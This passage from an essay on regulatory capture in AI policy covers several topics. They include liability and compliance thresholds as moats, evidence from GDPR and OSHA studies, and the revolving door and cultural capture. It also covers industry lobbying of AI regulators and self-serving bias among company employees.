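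Liability makes a weak moat because companies pay most of the cost only if something goes wrong. A newcomer with $5 million in assets also has little more than $5 million to lose, whereas a court can make a rich company pay in full. This is one reason to take seriously the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* for relying on general law, such as the law of negligence, instead of new statutes for each technology. But a rule that barely protects established companies may still serve the public badly, because if the newcomer causes $500 million of damage, its victims will go mostly uncompensated.

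An exemption from liability can be a moat too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes voluntary certification of developers by private bodies that the government authorises. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If certification cost $30 million a year, the leading developers could afford this protection but small companies could not. Under the proposal, several certifiers would compete, partly on price, which might keep certification affordable.

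A testing delay could help or hurt the leaders. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has to wait six months for approval needs $60 million before its first sale, while its established rival keeps selling last year's model. But if the rule covers only the most capable models, it delays whoever is ahead. A company with a four-month lead would lose most of it in a three-month wait if its followers could keep working.

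A ban on open-weight models gives closed companies the largest gain relative to its cost. Like the suppression of margarine that Stigler thought butter producers would want, it removes a substitute and imposes no requirements on the companies that benefit. A rule can have this effect without mentioning open weights. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them, and cannot guarantee safeguards that users can remove. A law that required all developers to do both would effectively ban open-weight models. Such a law might still be justified, because a dangerous model is a greater risk without safeguards, but closed companies would profit whether or not it was.

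Penalties can also weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the maximum fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The maximum is therefore €20 million for every company with revenue below €500 million. That is 40 percent of revenue for a company with €50 million and 5 percent for one with €400 million.

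### Europe's privacy law

Economists have closely studied the GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018. It applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site contacted 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5.

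Large vendors lost less than small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171 (about 17 percent) across all vendors and by 25 percent in advertising. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's in 98.9 percent of cases.

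This differs from the mechanism in the worked example because the websites made the choice. They may have kept large vendors because the products were better, or because a well-known company seemed less of a legal risk. If legal risk was the reason, a rule can create a moat by making customers nervous about small companies, even when those companies could afford to comply.

A company's market share can also rise without its profit rising. If a vendor has 20 of the 100 connections in a market, and the market shrinks to 85 connections while the vendor's share rises to 23 percent, it ends up with fewer than 20. The law had other costs for Google, including fines from the French privacy regulator of €100 million in December 2020 for its use of cookies and another €150 million in January 2022.

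Most of the effect was also short-lived. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had roughly returned to their earlier levels, although advertising remained 6.3 percent more concentrated. The rebound is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing before the law, regulators issued few fines in 2018, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites. They put more trust in the sudden change around the deadline, which is hard to explain by anything other than the law.

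Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 to look for companies that had left the market or never entered it. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

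The estimate for exits is the less reliable of the two. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store around the same time, and the total number of apps on Apple's store did not suddenly fall by a third. The decline in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store. But the law applied to developers worldwide, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison.

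Many of the missing apps would have succeeded, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If nobody can tell in advance which newcomers will succeed, a rule that deters half of them probably deters about half of those that would have become serious competitors. The same uncertainty makes a moat's value hard to predict, even for the company it protects. Established developers did not necessarily profit from having fewer new rivals. Janßen and colleagues estimated that total app usage, and revenue with it, would eventually be 30.6 percent lower than without the law.

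Other research mostly agrees that the law burdened small companies, though findings differ by market. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in privacy alongside fewer start-ups, less innovation and more concentration. Martin and von Grafenstein, in a critical review of the economic literature, found significant flaws in some of the better-known papers but concluded that the law had, on balance, reduced innovation in Europe. By contrast, Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the law reduced concentration among social media companies up to 2020, but that the effect then became very weak. So the GDPR probably gave large companies an advantage in some markets, at least for a while.

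### Workplace and environmental rules

Research on American regulation suggests that it can favor large, established companies. *Measuring the Impact of Regulation on Small Firms* (2014) cites earlier studies in which regulation increased the size a company needed to produce efficiently, reduced the number of companies in an industry, and raised barriers to entry. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning to estimate compliance costs from regulatory documents for 1970 to 2018. When those costs rose, sales and profitability fell at small companies and increased at large ones.

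The best-known claim that companies use such rules against each other comes from *Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985). Bartel and Thomas studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and distinguished two ways the agencies' rules could favour some companies. With a compliance asymmetry, the same rule costs one company more than another, as when a small factory has to buy the same equipment as a large one. With an enforcement asymmetry, officials apply the rule more strictly to some companies. Bartel and Thomas had earlier found that OSHA enforced its rules more intensively, per worker, against small and non-union firms.

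They used data on manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 to estimate an equation of this form:

industry profit = a × R + b × (R × average firm size) + c × (R × share of workers in unions) + d × (R × share of workers in northern states) + other factors

*R* stands for the burden of regulation, which Bartel and Thomas measured by OSHA penalties and spending on pollution control. They expected *a* to be negative, because regulation costs money. They expected *b*, *c* and *d* to be positive, because they thought regulation gave large, unionised and northern firms an advantage over their rivals. If those advantages were large enough, the firms would gain overall. They also estimated a similar equation for wages, since some of any gain might go to workers.

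The wage results fit the theory. Regulation was associated with lower pay in industries made up of small, non-union firms in the South and West, and with higher pay in industries with many large, unionised firms in the North. The profit results were mixed. Heavily unionised and northern industries appeared to profit from regulation, but Bartel and Thomas called the effect of firm size "extremely weak". They estimated that, with the other factors at their averages, regulation reduced profits at every firm size they reported, including the largest. They suggested that workers might have taken most of the gains, or that their profit data were poor.

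The moat theory predicts that large firms profit at the expense of small ones, but the evidence for this was weakest in the profit figures, which is a serious gap. The data also cover whole industries, so they can show that industries with larger firms fared better than industries with smaller ones, but they don't compare large and small firms competing in the same market.

Carpenter and Moss object to inferring purpose from these correlations. In 1985 Bartel and Thomas wrote that regulation had become a predatory device that "can be utilized" to enrich some firms. In the version they published in 1987, which Carpenter and Moss quote, they changed this to "indeed is utilized". Bartel and Thomas denied that the advantages were innocent by-products of safety policy. They pointed to rules and enforcement practices that widened the differences between firms, and to Congress's failure to reform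 agencies whose rules seemed to achieve little.

Selective enforcement is better evidence of favouritism than unequal costs, because officials decide whom to inspect. But inspectors might visit small firms more often because they expect more hazards there. Congressional inaction has even more possible explanations. Bartel and Thomas conceded in 1985 that their case for predation was incomplete, because they had not tested whether the rules' benefits to workers and the environment outweighed the costs.

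### The thresholds in California and New York

Two American state laws on frontier AI set thresholds meant to spare small companies these burdens. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers who, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious safety incidents.

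New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A start-up that has raised $2 billion and spent $300 million on training, but has sold almost nothing, would have been a large developer under the original test but is not one under the revenue test.

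The laws therefore resemble the version of the worked example with an exemption. The leading companies pay, and a rival with $50 million in revenue avoids the main costs, so the leaders gain little protection from small competitors. Any moat would have to hold back followers with revenue a little above $500 million. For such a company, the $30 million in the example would be a heavy burden, but publishing plans and reports probably costs much less. If it cost $2 million a year, a company with $600 million in revenue would spend about 0.3 percent of its revenue on it. A company that crossed the $500 million threshold would need only $4 million more in revenue to make up the cost, so it would have little reason to stay below the threshold.

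Fixed thresholds can cover more companies over time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller companies that may not be able to comply. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test protects them from the heaviest duties, but inflation and the industry's growth will push more companies above that threshold too. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature acts.

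### Do training costs already keep newcomers out?

Defenders of such laws can also argue that training a frontier model is so expensive that the cost of compliance hardly matters. As a rough estimate, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours of chip time and cost about $140 million. Compliance would add less than 2 percent to that if it cost $2 million a year, but more than a fifth if it cost $30 million a year.

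So the argument works well for cheap duties but badly for expensive ones. A company that can raise $140 million can usually raise $142 million, but it may not be able to raise $170 million. Delays and official discretion are also hard to express as a percentage of training costs. If a regulator can refuse permission to release a model, investors risk losing the whole $140 million.

If training costs already exclude every newcomer to AI, a new rule cannot exclude any more, and the leading companies would pay for compliance without gaining any protection from newcomers. Critics of these companies sometimes overlook this, but they can't consistently say both that newcomers have no chance anyway and that the leaders want regulation to stop them.

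But the leaders also compete with companies that don't train the largest models. Many adapt an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train. Others reach similar results with less computing power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the cost of a given capability will fall by a factor of about ten within a year. High training costs do not keep these rivals out. Most of them fall below the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but requiring a licence for every capable model, or banning open weights, would affect them. A company that asked for either of those rules would have far more to gain than one that supported the two state laws.

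## How companies influence officials

A company that would profit from a rule still has to get officials to adopt it. It can make its case to them, fund them, hire them, control what they know, or become the kind of company they admire. Some of these methods leave much better records than others, so anyone who looks only at lobbying registers and donations may miss a lot of the influence.

| Channel | Where to look for traces | What usually remains unclear |
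|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and meetings | Lobbying registers, officials' diaries, written comments | Whether officials would have decided the same way anyway |
| Donations | Campaign finance filings | Whether the money changed a politician's mind or rewarded an ally |
| Revolving door | Employment histories, notices that former officials file | Whether the official did anything to earn the job |
| Control of information | Leaks, lawsuits, inquiries after an accident | What the company knew, and when |
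| Cultural capture | Private emails, later testimony | Whether sympathy changed the decision, and whether the company cultivated it |

### Lobbying, meetings and donations

Lobbying records mostly show who had access. In 2010 Congress passed a major financial reform law and left the agencies to write the detailed rules. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said that his agency had held 475 meetings in five months, and that probably more than 90 percent were with large institutions or corporations. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) contrasts this with the debate in Congress, in which a coalition of hundreds of progressive groups took part. The coalition stayed together afterwards, but unlike the banks, it could not send people to the agencies month after month.

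Industry has a similar lead in AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023. Industry hired 85 percent of them. Of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023, 77 percent were with AI companies and their associations.

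These figures do not show what the lobbyists asked for. Companies often lobby through trade associations, and one congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anyone investigating a company's position should therefore check what its trade associations asked for, as well as what its chief executive told the press.

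Companies can also influence an agency through other parts of government. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) describes how they persuade legislators who control an agency's budget to put pressure on it, or persuade the White House to appoint an administrator who dislikes the agency's mission. Such an administrator may sincerely believe in small government and need no further persuasion from companies. This lobbying would not appear in the agency's own meeting records.

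A donor can influence politicians before giving any money. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Campaign finance filings don't show when a politician drops a bill because she fears donations to her opponent.

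### When a regulator hides what it learns

Regulators often depend on a company for facts about itself. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, analyses what happens when a regulator learns such a fact and can keep it from the legislature.

In a simplified version of their model, Congress wants an electricity company to keep supplying a city but does not know whether the company needs $100 million a year or only $80 million, so it pays $100 million to be safe. If the company needs only $80 million, it collects a rent of $20 million. Congress therefore employs a regulator to investigate. She sometimes finds proof that the company can manage on $80 million, and otherwise finds nothing. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it and say she found nothing.

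If she discloses the proof, Congress cuts the payment and the rent disappears. The company would therefore spend up to $20 million to keep her quiet. But it has to disguise the favour, perhaps as a well-paid job in a few years' time, and this is wasteful. Suppose that each dollar of benefit to her costs the company 1 + k dollars. She has no financial reason to hide the proof if

reward for disclosure ≥ (rent that disclosure would destroy) / (1 + k)

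If k is 1, the $20 million the company spends is worth only $10 million to the official, so a $10 million reward is enough to keep her honest.

Legislatures rarely pay civil servants $10 million for a report, but they can shrink the company's stake instead. Congress could reimburse the company's actual costs and let it keep a quarter of whatever it saves below $100 million. This would cut the rent to $5 million and the necessary reward to $2.5 million. But the company would gain only 25 cents from each dollar it saves, so it would have less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of industry influence pushes governments towards weak incentives of this kind.

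"The Politics of Government Decision-Making: A Theory of Regulatory Capture" (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) finds that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress uninformed than when it gains from efficient regulation. This suggests that anyone investigating capture could ask which facts would cost the company money if they came out, and who in government already knew them.

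### The revolving door

A future job is an especially convenient favour because nobody has to mention it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower or investigator can expose. The revolving door can work without such an agreement because officials can see how the industry has treated their predecessors. The lack of an incriminating document is therefore weaker evidence of innocence here than in a bribery case.

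Officials' moves from regulators to industry are easy to document. Over one five-year period, former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filed 789 notices that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency, according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door*. Some filed within days of leaving. But a count of job changes cannot show whether any of them went easy on a future employer.

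Tabakovic and Wollmann studied US patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (2018). Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many leave after a few years to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. By 2024, an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney could earn up to $160,000.

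Tabakovic and Wollmann matched about a million patent decisions from 2001 to 2015 with examiners' later jobs. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within small specialist units, so examiners could not pick the best applications from a favourite law firm. Examiners who later moved to law firms granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that hired them than to other firms. The difference persisted when Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for how lenient each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was with other examiners.

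There is an innocent explanation. An examiner might see excellent applications from a firm, approve them on their merits, and decide that she would like to work there. Several further results count against it:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. These firms never hired them but might have done.
- The favouritism grew with the chance of a job. It averaged about 7 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
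- Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents. If the applications had been unusually good, we would expect more citations.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between an agency's policy and its industry's wishes, because it compares how the same officials treated different firms. It also shows harm to the public, which has to respect patents that a stricter examiner might have refused. But it doesn't show that the law firms intended to influence examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit agreements, and that an examiner may just avoid annoying someone she will soon ask for a job. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent and action by the industry, so this evidence wouldn't be enough to meet it.

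### Officials who get hired for being tough

An official who wants a job in the industry might also try to earn it by doing her current job well, so the revolving door could make regulators work harder if employers want skill and inside knowledge. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues, which found that law firms defending companies against the SEC tended to hire the agency's harsher lawyers. They also cite research on bank examiners that found no evidence of capture.

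Their own data partly support this view. Excluding the favoured firms, patents granted by examiners who later joined law firms received about 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by other examiners. These examiners may have been better than average at their jobs except when a possible employer was involved.

The findings are compatible because officials impress employers in different ways. A law firm that needs someone to fight the SEC in court learns a lot about an SEC lawyer by watching that lawyer beat the firm's clients, while a firm that files patents learns less about an examiner from having its applications refused. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that whether the revolving door is desirable depends on the agency.

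The patent figures may not apply to AI policy. A junior examiner decides many similar cases with little supervision, whereas a congressional aide working on an AI bill shares the work with colleagues, committees and other offices. Favouritism by one aide might have less effect on the outcome, and it would be harder to measure.

It is also not obvious from the figures that such moves should be banned. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban might stop capable people from joining the agency. A waiting period before former officials can lobby their old colleagues is a milder restriction, but it does little about favours they did before leaving.

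### Cultural capture

Officials can favour an industry without expecting anything from it. Kwak describes three routes to this kind of cultural capture.

The first is identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when the groups are assigned at random. Swiss army officers in training, for example, were randomly assigned to platoons and trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. Kwak argues that American bank regulators tended to see bankers as part of their own group. Before 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect financial consumers, so few people became bank regulators to defend borrowers. That year, staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator.

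Officials also defer to status. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz answers but in fact more or less at random. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. By the 1990s bankers had wealth and glamour, and some of the best-known economists shared their faith in financial innovation. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that Nobel laureates supported.

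The third route is through relationships, which influence officials because it is harder to act against someone you will meet again. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he came away from a 2009 meeting with US Treasury officials with more sympathy for them, and had therefore been "corrupted, a little". Kwak, who attended a similar meeting, notes that the only material benefit offered was cookies. In that case the officials were influencing their critics, but lobbyists can use the same method on officials.

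The experiments show that identity, status and relationships affect people's judgement in general. Bank regulators did often side with banks. In 2003, one regulator received more than 2,700 letters about its plans to exempt national banks from more state laws. Most of the letters, excluding form letters, opposed the plans, but the regulator kept the plans' central provisions.

The link between cultural capture and deregulation is the weak point in Kwak's argument. Kwak concedes that regulators may have found the case for free financial markets convincing on its merits, and that presidents appointed officials who already believed in it. Cultural capture also cannot explain by itself why deregulation happened when it did, since human nature did not change in the 1990s. Kwak suggests, plausibly but without testing it, that finance became harder to understand while the pay gap between bankers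 and regulators widened.

### How could anyone prove it?

Private correspondence may show whether officials have adopted an industry's way of thinking. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses emails from the SEC's investigation of the bank Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives, but colleagues opposed him. The head of the team that investigated such investments had argued for leniency, saying that people accused of breaking securities law were mostly good people who had done one bad thing. Kidney warned his colleagues against adopting "the thinking of those sponsoring these structures".

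Kwak calls the first email a smoking gun. It is good evidence that sympathy entered into the decision, which is more than most accusers can find. But he admits he cannot tell whether the SEC would have won the broader case, so the decision might have been the same without the sympathy. Nothing in the email suggests that Goldman encouraged that sympathy, either.

A better test would compare officials whose exposure to an industry differs for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If an agency assigned inspectors to companies at random, researchers could see whether inspectors were more lenient towards managers who had attended the same university as they had. An agency could also show all its staff the same proposal, on a bank's letterhead for half of them and a consumer group's for the rest.

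The patent data come close to the first of these tests. Examiners who later joined law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, but Tabakovic and Wollmann found no such pattern among examiners who stayed at the patent office. Loyalty to a familiar place should have influenced both groups, so the prospect of a job seems to explain the favouritism better. Cultural capture may still be common elsewhere, but an investigator should rule out material motives before concluding that it is the cause.

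### What experts saw in AI policy in early 2024

The best early account of how companies influence AI policy comes from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024, when the United States had hardly any regulation of general-purpose AI to capture. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, but did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The experts saw a table of possible channels of influence before saying which ones mattered most.

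Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and offered their own voluntary commitments as a model for the law. A former congressional staffer said that companies also liked to move the argument into technical detail, where they knew more than anyone else present.

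Experts mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in thirteen interviews. In nine, they mentioned control of information, for instance when companies would not say what data they had used to train their models. In seven, they mentioned status, including the wish of some politicians to be seen with a famous technology executive. Some experts also mentioned influence through universities and the press. But nobody suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak thinks bank regulators identified with banks.

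Experts disagreed about the revolving door. Two independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company. Others thought the revolving door was not yet a major problem but might become one once there were rules to interpret.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One said AI companies were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not managed to commercialise their products. The other thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is out of date, since the leading developers now have large businesses to protect. The second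 still holds to some extent, but only for rivals that train the largest models themselves.

Most of the experts did not think capture had already happened in the United States, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Their answers are a useful baseline but not conclusive, because Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and many of the experts worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. The counts also measure how often experts named a channel, which may have little to do with how much it changed policy.

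### Who brings evidence to regulators?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm an agency with more technical material than it can assess. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract every source the comments cited, then checked samples by hand.

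Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group, but they cited relatively few sources. A business comment of typical length cited about four, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

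Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience while their associations supply the legal argument. Counting only the companies' comments therefore underestimates how much evidence the industry provides.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work, although they had also expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in public health debates. Just 38 organisations, including businesses, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of all such citations.

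They find little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control over what regulators know. This seems right for flooding, but the comments cannot show what happened in private meetings or what companies held back, which is the danger in Laffont and Tirole's model.

It is also unclear how much the comments matter. Many of the proposals have not led to rules, so Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the evidence changed anything. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency that quotes a company's comment may simply be preparing to defend its rule in court.

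### Why regulators need the industry

Regulators who refused to talk to companies would avoid most of these problems, but they would probably write worse rules. AI developers know things about their models that nobody else does, and a regulator who has never asked how a company tests its models may demand a test that doesn't work. The CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* argues that financial regulators and firms also have to deal with each other often, because the firms know more. The institute represents investment professionals, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Wei and colleagues also regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable.

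The same person often gives both helpful and self-serving advice. A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress both useful information and points that suited the company.

Technology companies have also funded positions for technical experts in Congress. One of the experts told Wei and colleagues that companies may do this because badly designed rules are bad for business. Another said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may have spotted bad ideas, or they may have shared their sponsors' outlook. One would have to look at the proposals they talked their offices out of to tell which.

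Wei and colleagues recommend that governments pay for more in-house expertise and fund universities and civil society groups independently of industry. Kwak suggests assigning some officials to argue against their agency's prevailing view. Both measures would make misleading claims easier to catch without reducing the number of meetings with companies. Frequent meetings are therefore more worrying at an agency that cannot check what companies tell it.

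## How companies influence policy through their employees

An official who distrusts a company's lobbyists may prefer to talk to its engineers, who know more about the technology and usually believe what they say. But a job can change what people believe, some employers ask their staff to take part in politics, and rich employees can fund groups that argue for their views. Employees sometimes stop their company from doing what it wants, though. An official therefore needs some idea of how employees formed their opinions before treating them as independent evidence.

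### How a workforce comes to agree

A company can fill up with people who hold convenient opinions without persuading anybody. Suppose 30 percent of AI engineers think that powerful AI is dangerous and that a careful company should build it before a careless one does. A company with a reputation for that view hires 40 percent of the engineers who share it and 5 percent of the rest. The share of its staff who hold the view is

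(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05)

or about 77 percent. If 5 percent of the believers and 20 percent of the doubters then leave each year, and the company hires nobody new, the share rises to about 85 percent after three years. Nobody in this example has changed her mind.

Pay can also change employees' minds. AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, and an engineer with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if a new rule cuts the company's value by 10 percent. One engineer's opinion rarely changes the outcome, so she has little reason to lobby against the rule, and being wrong about it has almost no consequences for her. But she would find it unpleasant to conclude that her employer is harming the public and that she is getting rich from it. She may therefore check the critics' arguments for mistakes more carefully than she checks the company's. This is motivated reasoning,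 which means sincerely reaching the conclusions that suit one's interests.

An employee's colleagues probably influence her views too. Kwak argued that bank regulators sympathised with bankers because of shared identity, status and relationships. All three should be stronger among people who work in the same office every day.

Companies also reward some arguments more than others. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, or had done so within the past three years. These workers had little authority over products and made progress mainly when they could present an ethical problem as one of legal compliance or product quality. Employees who learn this may eventually stop making other kinds of arguments.

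### Experiments on self-serving bias

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what is fair or likely in one's own favour. They used a real case from Texas in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and another the driver, and both knew they had the same 27 pages of case material. Each guessed how much a judge who had read those pages awarded, and could earn a reward for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each side lost $5,000 in make-believe legal fees for every five minutes without one. If they failed to settle, the defendant had to pay the judge's award of $30,560.

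*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) found that plaintiffs' guesses were, on average, almost twice as high as defendants'. Participants were probably not bluffing, since they were better off guessing accurately.

Pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle, but bias was not necessarily the cause, since the same people might have been both poor judges and stubborn negotiators. The team therefore ran another version in 1995, in which some pairs learned their roles before reading the case and others only afterwards (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew their roles while reading were less likely to settle. People seem to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate after learning which side they are on. If so, an engineer who first studies AI regulation after joining a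 company is more likely to adopt its view than one who studied it before.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues tested a way to reduce this bias. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the case as plaintiff and defendant, and in 23 of the pairs each student first had to list the weaknesses of their own side. The gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses averaged $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs that listed weaknesses, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. Telling people about the bias had not helped in an earlier experiment, because they expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An official could try the same method by asking a company's engineers for the best arguments against their employer's position.

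The effect on settlements may be weaker than these results suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements among pairs who knew their roles from the start, but the difference was much smaller. They considered the replication a success, although their own statistical analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect.

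To judge employees, though, we need to know whether a role biases people's private opinions, and the evidence on that is better. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment in which 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and their two agents. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to independent experts' estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

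Agents who received a fixed fee were also biased, even though they gained nothing from a high or low price. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between them and agents whose pay depended on the price. Being on someone's side seems to have been enough to bias them. Taking away employees' shares might therefore leave much of their bias in place. But the agents stood to make only a few dollars, so the experiment cannot show how much several million dollars in shares would bias someone.

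Professional training doesn't seem to prevent this. Moore and colleagues also asked 139 professional auditors to review invented accounts that pushed the limits of accepted practice. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29 percent of the accounts, compared with 21 percent among those who imagined working for an outside investor. Telling people to be objective isn't enough either. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. The researchers told them to be fair, but their judgements still favoured the side they had been given.

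A company's employees can sincerely hold views that suit it. This makes capture harder to prove under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry to act knowingly. But managers can still choose which sincere views policymakers hear. If 100 engineers hold a range of honest opinions about a bill, managers can send the three whose opinions suit the company to testify. The engineers' honesty is then little evidence of the managers' motives.

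### When employers ask staff to take part in politics

Employers can also ask their workers for political help. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics*, Georgia Pacific, Cintas and other large American companies sent their workers election endorsements in 2012 and predicted job losses or plant closures if the endorsed candidates lost. *How Employers Recruit Their Workers into Politics* (2016) explains that since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, many private employers can legally recruit workers into politics and discipline or dismiss those who refuse.

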